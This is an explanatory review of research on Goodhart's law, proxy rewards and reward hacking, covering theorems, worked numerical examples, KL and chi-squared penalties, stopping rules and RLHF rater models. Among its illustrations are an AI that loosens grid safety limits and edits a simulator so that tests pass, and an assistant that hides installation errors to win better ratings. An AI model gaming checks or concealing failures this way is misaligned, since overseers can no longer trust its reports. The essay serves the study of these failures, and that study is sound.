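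A difference of only 0.2 percentage points is enough to make the right-hand square irrelevant. The robot can expect 0.501 per turn on the left, but less than 0.5 if it divides its time between the two squares, because it wastes turns crossing the middle. Someone who cares only about the right-hand square would object to this policy only after learning that the robot had gone left. She should accept it in advance, before anyone knows which side the evidence will favour, because pursuing the likelier reward gives her an even chance of getting everything, while sharing is certain to give her less than half.

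So concentrating on one goal isn't irrational in itself. Armstrong concludes that people who fear it must know something about their values that the example leaves out, and he goes through what that might be.

**The true reward may be missing.** The robot's list contains both possible rewards, and each was equally likely to come out ahead. But an AI that prefers simple explanations will tend to give a complicated true reward less probability than a simple proxy. In the extreme case, the true reward isn't on the list, as with the AI whose only theories were paperclips and staples. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve, and the hardest to be sure of having solved.

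**The true reward may be harder to increase than the others.** Imagine that an AI is 90 per cent sure it should help people flourish and 10 per cent sure it should raise a number in a database labelled "flourishing". It can either improve real lives by 10 points or raise the number by 1,000. Improving lives is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and editing the database 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it edits the database. The more candidate rewards an AI considers, the more likely it is that one of them will be this easy to increase. Armstrong proposes putting all the candidates on a common scale, so that the best achievable result under each counts the same. He notes that every known way of doing this introduces small distortions.

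**Returns may diminish.** Armstrong changes the robot's rewards so that they decline very gently. After *n* turns on a square, the next one there is worth 1/(log *n* + 1) instead of 1. After 1,000 turns on the left and one on the right, another turn on the left would be worth about 0.13 and another on the right 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these become 0.06 and 0.50, so the robot has good reason to cross over. He finds that the robot will keep going back to both squares forever as long as it gives both rewards some probability and values later turns a little less than earlier ones.

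Armstrong thinks this explains much of the fear of Goodhart's law, because people know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. He expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times larger will usually leave the world much worse. In the money example, moving one unit from friendship to money when she has 50 of each makes her worse off by only 0.0004. Moving 49 units makes her worse off by 3.2, about 8,000 times as much.

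**The rewards may conflict.** Suppose there is also a square worth 0.7 if the left-hand reward is the true one and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. The robot's expected reward there is 0.6 per turn, which is more than 0.501, so it chooses that square even though it isn't the best one under either reward. To find this compromise, the robot has to maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, rather than only the most likely reward. But if the square is worth 1.5 under the left-hand reward and −0.1 under the right-hand one, the expected reward is 0.70 and the robot will go there, even though that may do active harm.

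A commenter worried that limited resources would usually put rewards in conflict. Armstrong replied that resource limits are compatible with mutual gain, as in most of the economy, and that the real danger is goals for which one side's win is the other's loss. His example is the conflict between wanting a future full of flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar distinction in economics, where effort on one task can make another task harder or easier. Earning money can help or hinder a friendship. It pays for the train ticket to see a friend, but working overtime may leave no time for the visit.

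Rohin Shah commented that the whole case assumes the AI can't learn more about the true reward. If it can, he wrote, pursuing either the most likely reward or the average of the possible rewards is almost always worse than learning more. Armstrong agreed. For example, over 100 turns, a robot that guessed and went left would average about 50 points, while one that spent a single turn finding out which side was correct would average about 99.

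An AI that makes the known-reward assumption will tend to think it is in the robot's position, and will commit to the most likely goal even if none of the conditions that make this harmless hold.

### Can an AI allow for Goodhart's law?

Even if people know that maximising a proxy tends to go wrong, telling the AI only that its goal might be mistaken makes no difference if it considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite. Armstrong shows this in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let *U* be the true reward, *V* the proxy and *W* = *U* − *V* the error. If the AI knows *V* and considers opposite values of *W* equally likely, the errors cancel out on average, so it maximises *V* just as it would if it were certain that *V* was right.

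In Armstrong's example, a factory should make nails but rewards its AI for making straight pieces of metal. If the factory normally makes 100 pieces, all of them nails, and a powerful AI instead makes a million pieces and no nails, the true reward falls from 100 to 0. If the AI's reward were wrong in the opposite direction, people would want twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and the true reward would rise from 100 to two million. Nobody wants that, but an AI with symmetric beliefs about the error gives it the same probability as people wanting nails.

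People know more than that. They expect the true reward to be higher if the factory carries on as usual than if an AI maximises the proxy:

E[*U* | usual policy] > E[*U* | proxy-maximising policy].

An AI that accepts this can rule out the opposite error and many others like it. The remaining errors no longer cancel out, so the AI maximises *V* plus their average instead of the proxy alone. The restriction also gets tighter as the AI becomes more powerful. If it could make a billion pieces instead of a million, the error would have to outweigh a billion.

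This may not help much. One commenter pointed out that the AI has learned only that one policy is bad. Unless it knows something about the structure of the error, it can look for a different policy that also scores very high on the proxy and that nobody has ruled out. Someone conceded in reply that a single bit of information can't help much.

Another commenter used an example to show why even quite detailed knowledge might not tell an AI when to stop. A person's true reward is *x* + 2*y*, but she tells the AI to maximise *x* because *y* has always been 10 in her experience and she has never noticed that it matters. Both variables draw on a shared pool of 20 units. At first *x* is 2 and her true reward is 22. The AI uses the unused units to raise *x* to 10, and her reward rises to 30. After that it can raise *x* only by reducing *y*. When *x* reaches 20, *y* is 0 and her reward is down to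 20, lower than before the AI began.

The harm begins when the spare resources run out, even though nothing in this example has diminishing returns. An AI might know that the reward is a weighted sum, that the proxy leaves out exactly one thing, and that the proxy and the missing thing compete for resources, and still not know when to stop. If there were no spare resources at the start, it shouldn't begin at all, and if the missing thing were worth less than *x*, it should never stop.

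### Do human values fit these models?

Diminishing returns seem a safe assumption for most of what people want. Theorem 2 also requires compactness, which Neth argues is the wrong condition. Compactness means there is no limit to how bad things can get. If there is a worst possible outcome, the theorem no longer applies, yet an AI could still push someone most of the way there. Compactness also doesn't guarantee harm, because a high floor can prevent it. In one of Neth's examples, an AI maximises happiness and ignores beauty. If the world starts with 2 units of each, its total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. If it starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

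Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. In the money example, Actual Balance holds if friendship can fall to 5 and fails if it can't fall below 20, which matches what happens to her in each case.

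This condition can also apply to people who have no finished reward function. It requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, without numbers, and Neth notes that the ordering can have gaps. The would-be emigrant who can't rank political freedom against security may still be sure that her present life is better than any life without freedom. People can often make judgements like this from a partial model. So the argument that an incomplete proxy eventually does harm doesn't require a true reward in the full sense. But like Theorems 1 and 2, it concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

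The model also leaves out proxies that include everything a person cares about but get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. In its example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its reward rises with both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. It may get the most reward by serving as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction altogether. The paper's theorem applies to any bounded set of possible states. If the true reward is as low as *η* in any state where no attribute can be improved without giving up some of another, then some proxy that values all the right things will lead a sufficiently powerful AI to an outcome that bad.

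How serious this is depends on the proxy's form as well as its weights. If the AI in the money example maximises *a* ln *m* + ln *f*, it counts money *a* times as heavily as friendship. When *a* is 2, it stops at 67 units of money and she gets 7.71, close to the best possible 7.82. She is not back where she started until *a* reaches 9. But if the AI maximises 51*m* + 49*f*, it will go all the way to 100 units of money, because trading friendship for money always raises a linear proxy that gives money more weight. A proxy with diminishing returns and badly wrong weights would be far safer for her than one with constant returns and nearly the right weights.

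Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be disastrous. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. Its reward function agrees with people's values for the three safe settings but gives the collision the highest score. A random check would find the function correct three times out of four, but an AI that maximises it will choose the crash every time. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single wrong value could be enough to cause a crash. They stress that they show only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that even when the measure omits no attribute, optimisation can do harm if very large errors in the measure are common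 enough.

Some critics doubt that the attribute model explains much. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, one reviewer thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that rewards and costs rise with every attribute. Put plainly, the reviewer wrote, Theorem 2 is close to the claim that going arbitrarily far makes things arbitrarily bad unless it is possible to go arbitrarily far without that happening. This is a fair description of the short proof. The theorem is still useful because it shows what someone has to deny to call an incomplete proxy safe: that resources are limited, that more of one thing can't make up for the loss of another, or that the AI can push the omitted things low enough to matter.

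Another reviewer questioned whether a fixed list of numbers that yields a single score can represent human preferences. Much of the evidence about partial preferences supports that doubt. "Friendship" in the model is a quantity that means the same in every possible world, but in Armstrong's account such words have a firm meaning only in familiar situations, and an AI that optimises hard will create unfamiliar ones. For example, it might provide thousands of devoted artificial companions, and the person might have no settled view on whether they count as friends.

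Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* what a model must contain to test the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. One of their conditions is that concepts such as "happy" or "human" must not be basic ingredients of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. By that standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems can show what happens when an AI leaves friendship out, but not what happens when it includes friendship and its idea of friendship stops matching ours.

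The floors are the easiest part of the model to check against ordinary life. A tea machine can affect almost nothing that it ignores, so its omissions do little harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the real target, and that the result depends on the measure, the environment and the choices open to the AI. An AI that managed someone's career, calendar and messages could damage her friendships much more than a tea machine could, even with the same proxy and the same mistake about what she wants. Conversely, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the AI's capabilities are limited enough.

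## How much optimisation is too much, and can more information prevent harm?

An AI that ignores friendship would do better if its designers told it about friendship. It might then go wrong over something else, so they would have to tell it about that too, and so on through everything people care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* derives a minimum for how much information a proxy reward must contain about the true reward before a very capable AI can safely maximise the proxy, and argues that nobody could supply that much. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the claim about what people could supply also depends on some very large numbers that the theorem doesn't provide.

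### Two ways of knowing nothing

In the paper's model, an AI chooses a policy (a complete plan for how to act), the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and the true reward scores the outcome between −1 and 1. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the AI reached it. The designers fix the proxy reward at the start. The AI then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

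The paper defines catastrophe using two ignorant AIs. The first knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. An example is a humanoid robot whose neural network has random settings. It falls over and lies there, and people carry on as before. The best expected true reward from a policy of this kind is the "contemporary value", *V*₀.

The second AI understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with people's wishes, such as the output of another random network. It competently rearranges the world into some arbitrary pattern, which is probably not good for people. The best expected true reward from such a goal is the "primordial value", and the paper considers settings where this value is close to zero and far below *V*₀.

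A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold *V*† that lies between these two baselines. The threshold can be as high as *V*₀, in which case even a small loss compared with the present counts as catastrophic.

The paper's example is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a serious blackout much more likely. An AI that made random changes would have done little damage, because almost none of them would have been accepted. The designers could close this loophole once they knew about it, but the paper argues that there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

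### Why a safe proxy needs a contingency plan

When the designers write the proxy, they don't know which outcomes the AI will turn out to be able to bring about. The paper calls an outcome's attainability the highest probability with which an AI that knows its environment could produce it, averaged over the environments it might be in. Theorem 1 then states that if the AI performs at or above the threshold,

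*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *b*).

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward, and *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline term *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the second ignorant AI obtains. *D* measures how far apart two probabilities are:

*D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

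The paper explains the result with a simple special case, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose each outcome is safe, with a reward of 1, with probability 0.01, and otherwise has a reward of 0. Each is attainable with probability one in a million, and all of this is independent. (The paper also assumes that a random policy is more likely to lead somewhere safe than a random choice of outcome would be, so that knowing nothing at all is better than pursuing an arbitrary goal.)

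This amounts to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and then drawing one group to be attainable. The designers have to write the proxy before the draw. The AI then takes the outcome in the drawn group with the highest proxy reward. For the AI to reach a safe outcome half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the million groups. If the proxy were written in complete ignorance, the top-scoring outcome would be safe in one group in a hundred.

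Raising the chance from 0.01 to 0.5 in a single group takes at least *D*(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or 2.33 bits. Nothing the designers say about one group helps with any other, so the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits. The safe outcomes at the top of each group work as a contingency plan, which has to be long because most of its entries will turn out to be unattainable.

### Does the minimum reach an impossible size?

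In that example it doesn't. 2.33 million bits is less than 0.3 megabytes, about the size of a small photograph. If the designers had to convey it through yes-or-no comparisons, which carry at most one bit each, they would need at least 2.3 million of them, which would be laborious but possible. The following table varies the invented numbers and keeps the threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
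|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1.7 gigabytes |

These are minimums, so a proxy could carry far more information and still be dangerous. But they don't show that safety is impossible.

The paper supposes that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome for the grid's AI is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. A contingency plan with millions or billions of entries would then take millions or billions of terabytes, which is prohibitively large.

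However, by the paper's formula, the information needed to find a safe record depends on what share of records are safe, not on how long they are. If one record in a hundred is safe, finding one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. It takes a terabyte only if about one record in 2^(8 trillion), a number with 2.4 trillion digits, is safe.

Such a tiny share is plausible, because nearly all conceivable terabyte-long records are noise, and records of a working power grid are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. But people can rule out almost all the noisy records with a short instruction like "Keep the lights on", without judging each one. Theorem 1 doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest.

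The paper acknowledges this limitation, and Theorem 2 allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula is the same except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable together or not at all. If they aren't, the minimum can be much lower. For example, if a group has 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the group has about a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,300.

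A single easily attainable group is also enough to make the minimum trivial. Suppose one group is "the grid runs much as it did before", and the AI could achieve this 90 per cent of the time by doing nothing. Then *p* is at least 0.9, and the minimum is less than three bits. A useful proxy may still be hard to write, but the theorem no longer rules one out.

Independence between groups is also hard to believe, since someone who dreads a blackout in January will dread one in February. Both theorems also assume that an AI can learn nothing about which outcomes are good from which ones it can attain. But people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves, so outcomes close to the present are probably both easier to reach and better than most.

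More basically, the prohibitive figures are hard to reconcile with the assumption that people know their true reward. The true reward would be a perfectly safe proxy for itself, so by the theorem it must contain at least the minimum information. If that minimum is a million terabytes, a person's true reward wouldn't fit in her head, so she couldn't know it. She might know a compact rule that scores every outcome, but then the scores wouldn't be independent. If people instead construct their preferences as questions arise, some of the information may not exist yet, and no message sent in advance could contain it. The paper notes that its theory covers only rewards fixed at the start, and that an AI should be able to do better if it keeps updating the proxy.

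Still, the assumption of independence exaggerates a real problem. A very capable AI could reach outcomes so unfamiliar that even "keep the lights on" no longer has a clear meaning. How much information a safe proxy needs depends on how far people's judgements carry over to such outcomes, and neither theorem estimates that.

### A little optimisation can still help

Designers can restrain the AI even when its proxy is poor. Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. A penalty limits how far it moves from those policies, and a number λ sets its optimisation strength. At λ = 0 the AI ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches a full maximiser. The theorem states that for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount and a positive λ with which the AI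 does better than *V*₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

The restrained AI chooses each policy with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward. Suppose it has 1,000 policies that it can't tell apart without the proxy. Half of them are worth 0.6 and have a proxy reward of 1. Another 499 are worth 0.4 and have a proxy reward of 0. The last one is worth 0, but because of a flaw in the proxy it has a proxy reward of 10. (The numbers are invented.)

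| λ | Chance of choosing the flawed policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.507 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.472 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.042 |

At λ = 0.2, the AI has started to favour the 500 good policies and still rarely picks the flawed one. By λ = 1, it picks the flawed policy almost every time.

The gain is tiny here, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a large one. It also shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. The proxy in the proof is a mix of a weak trace of the true reward and unrelated random noise. Designers with a real proxy would need to know that its errors are this harmless, and they would have to find the right λ without seeing the last column of the table.

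### Could a proxy be safe at any strength?

Nobody would need to set λ if the proxy and the true reward never conflicted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another that has a higher true reward. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can rank two policies equally even when one has a higher true reward.

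Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding off the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

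These cases are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with certainty. If it can act at random, a worse robot can score higher on the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60 per cent of the time, scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

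Skalse and colleagues prove that if the AI may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case in which one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the AI is limited to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or to policies with almost no randomness. If the AI has only a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but to recognise it, the designers must know how the true reward ranks everything on the list.

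This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues some excellent policy the AI would never have found. Their example is an AI that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy could therefore lead an AI astray, but the result doesn't show how likely that is. It does show that a person's answer isn't necessarily safe to optimise just because it is a simplified version of what she wants, as "money" and nearly every other answer would be. This rules out one defence of the known-reward assumption.

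### Why rare, large errors matter most

Suppose an AI compares many plans by a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. The highest-scoring plan probably scores so well partly because its error is positive, which is called a regressional Goodhart effect. If the true reward and the error are independent and follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, half of a high score is error on average. A plan that scores 4 has a true reward of 2 on average, and a plan that scores 6 has a true reward of 3. The AI overestimates the reward of the plan it picks, but picking plans with higher scores still increases the true reward on average.

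An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy reaches very high scores only under conditions where its usual relationship to the true reward no longer holds. For example, money usually gives people more choice, but it may not if an AI makes someone enormously rich by cutting her off from everyone she knows.

The effect of more optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. With a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of a large error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. On a bell curve, for example, the probability of an error more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², for instance, one error in a hundred is above 10 and one in a million is above 1,000.

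Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in the proxy score, assuming the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true reward has no upper limit, demanding an ever higher proxy score makes the expected true reward grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true reward falls back to the average across all plans, because an extreme score then almost certainly comes from an extreme error and is no guide to the plan's real worth. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, but it means that the effort of optimising is wasted, with an expected result no better or worse than choosing a plan at random.

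El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective an AI can be when large errors follow a power law like the one above. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is ρ, selecting a top fraction of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options. With 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent, and choosing safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

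All of this becomes less predictable when the error depends on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such a connection. When goal and error both follow bell curves, they find that the goal still rises in proportion to the measure, provided the goal varies more than the error does. Their formula for the proportion is

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

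where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, each extra point on the measure is worth 0.8 of a point in reality. The proviso matters. For a pair of bell curves with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the same expression gives −0.25, so pushing the measure up drives the goal down even though nothing is heavy-tailed.

They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with small values of the goal. The goal is never negative and averages 1. As the AI pushes the measure *m* higher, the expected goal falls roughly as 1/*m*² in one version and as 1/*m*³ in another. Oddly, the goal falls faster in the second version, even though large errors are rarer there. This is because a large error in that version goes with an even smaller value of the goal. An error above 10 is likely only if the goal is as low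 as about 1/100 in the first version and 1/1,000 in the second.

Kwa and colleagues give a case where optimisation is useless even though the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For middling plans, with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. All other plans have no error. A plan that scores above 8 could be a superb plan with no error, but fewer than one plan in 10¹⁵ is that good. It is vastly more likely to be a middling plan with a large positive error, so the AI ends up with middling plans.

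To use any of the reassuring results, designers must know how often huge errors occur and whether they are linked to the true reward. Both are hard to learn from ordinary experience, where huge errors are rare. They are even harder to learn when a person has only partial preferences, because she may have no settled judgement against which to measure the proxy's error in the situations that produce the highest scores.

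### Can a penalty keep an AI close to safe behaviour?

When developers train chatbots on human ratings, they commonly start from a base policy that behaves acceptably and penalise the AI for departing from it. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to what the new policy does. Developers hope that the policy will then change only when the gains outweigh the penalty, and will stay within the range of behaviour where the proxy is accurate.

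Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² under the base policy, an error above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. If the AI raises this to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward goes up by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If it instead produces errors above a billion once in a hundred million times, it still gains at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0000002. By choosing rarer and larger errors, the AI can raise its average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the divergence close to zero. With errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

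This AI nearly always behaves as the base policy would, so its average true reward is nearly the same. Kwa and colleagues add that this is only one kind of policy that scores highly, and that training may well find another. When errors are thin-tailed and independent, the penalty works, and gradually relaxing it lets the true reward rise without limit. Another remedy is to cap the proxy reward so that no error can be enormous, but this can create a new misspecification. For example, an AI that trades shares under a cap has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

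### When to stop

Designers could also stop optimising before the harm begins, instead of penalising distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of the problem to work out when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and moving in that direction increases the reward.

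At first the AI moves along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. Then the AI reaches a face of the solid, turns, and slides along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy. At each new face it turns further from the proxy's direction, and at some point it may start moving in a direction that lowers the true reward.

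Suppose the designers are sure that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. As long as the AI moves in a direction within 60 degrees of the proxy, that direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward, so the AI can't lower the true reward. It can safely move at 40 degrees, for example. If the next face would turn it to 70 degrees, it should stop, because some reward function within 30 degrees of the proxy would start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no other stopping point on the AI's path guarantees a better result.

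They tested the rule on small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of these without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the rule stops when any reward function within the angle could start to fall, even though most would have kept rising.

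The guarantee depends on the AI not underestimating the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward, and warn that if the real angle is larger than the estimate, the AI may do as much harm as one with no stopping rule. The known-reward assumption could cause this error, because an AI that takes a person's answers as reliable reports might estimate 20 degrees when the real angle is 50. It would then keep going while its movement was within 70 degrees of the proxy, even though that movement could be as much as 120 degrees from what she wants. At 120 degrees, her reward falls by half a unit for every unit the AI moves.

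### Staying where the proxy has a record

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe how designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with success under it. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to keep human drivers moving, and the designers want short journeys. Average speed looks like a good proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. But an AI that maximises average speed makes its cars block the slip roads onto the motorway, so motorway traffic flows freely while the drivers behind the blockade wait indefinitely.

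A correlated proxy, by their definition, has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, compared with the base policy, the AI's gain in true reward is at least

(1/*r*) × (*g* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Here *g* is the gain in proxy reward, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy changes the way the AI spends its time. If the AI now spends all its time in situations that took up half its time under the base policy, χ² is 1. If those situations took up only a thousandth of its time, χ² is 999.

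With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. With a χ² of 999, the subtracted term grows from 0.6 to about 19, and the proxy gain would have to exceed that many standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. A result above zero means the AI has made things better, but the formula doesn't show whether an improvement is available.

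In the traffic simulation, the base policy scored −2.28 on the true reward (in thousands), and an AI that maximised average speed without restraint scored −57.38. Adding a chi-squared penalty for spending time in unusual situations raised the AI's score to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of an AI trained on the true reward.

In a simulation of diabetes care, the penalty had to cover situations as well as actions to improve results. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An AI can give slightly less insulin than usual at each dose without any single dose looking odd, and the patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on unusual actions alone did no better than the base policy, while penalties that also covered the patient's condition did much better.

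*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward function with the given correlation. This strengthens the guarantee, raising the minimum gain in the same example from 0.375 to about 0.46. The derivation also shows that the correlation does not constrain the reward in situations the base policy never visits, so the worst reward function consistent with the evidence can be arbitrarily bad there. Both guarantees therefore apply only to policies that do only what the base policy sometimes does.

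To use them, designers need a base policy whose results they can accept and a figure for *r*, so they must be able to judge the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. People with partial preferences can often do this without a finished reward function that covers everything else, since ordinary behaviour mostly leads to situations they know how to judge. The drawback is that the AI can't enter situations the base policy never reaches. A cure for cancer found by a route no researcher would have tried would fall outside the guarantee, however good the cure was.

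## Do trained AI systems show the same pattern?

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings are optimising a proxy, so their systems can show whether the theorems describe anything real. The proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training one relies on the usual human model, under which a rater choosing between two answers prefers A to B with probability

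1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))),

where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are what the two answers are worth to her and β is how reliably she chooses. If β is 1, she picks an answer worth one unit more 73 per cent of the time, and one worth three units more 95 per cent of the time. Training works backwards from her choices to the rewards.

This again makes the known-reward assumption, treating each choice as noisy evidence of a fixed reward. Suppose raters have no view about which of two legal opinions is better but pick the more confident one 73 per cent of the time. The formula scores the confident opinion one unit higher, as it would if raters valued it that much more. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that if raters follow the formula and see everything that happens, enough comparisons completely determine the best behaviour. An AI trained on that basis therefore has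 no reason to ask raters anything more.

Such a system can go wrong for three reasons: the raters didn't know what they wanted, they knew but didn't see what the AI did, or the people in charge knew what they wanted but specified it badly. Only the first directly tests the known-reward assumption, because the other two also cause trouble for people who know their true reward perfectly.

### When raters see only part of what happened

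In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software on someone's computer, including a package called CUDA. The user rates the assistant after reading a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a command that hides errors. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

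An example with invented numbers shows what training would favour. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2 to the user, skipping CUDA is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2 because she can't fix a problem she doesn't know about. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a failure was hidden.

| What the assistant does | Real value | Value as it looks to the user |
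|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.2 |
| Installs it and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |

Training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, honest installation would look better to her only if she suspected a hidden failure in more than half of all silent logs.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure takes one of two forms. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. So a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse must either increase the overestimate, which they call deceptive inflation, or reduce the underestimate at some real cost, which they call overjustification. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves no time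 to discuss what to do next. (The proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.)

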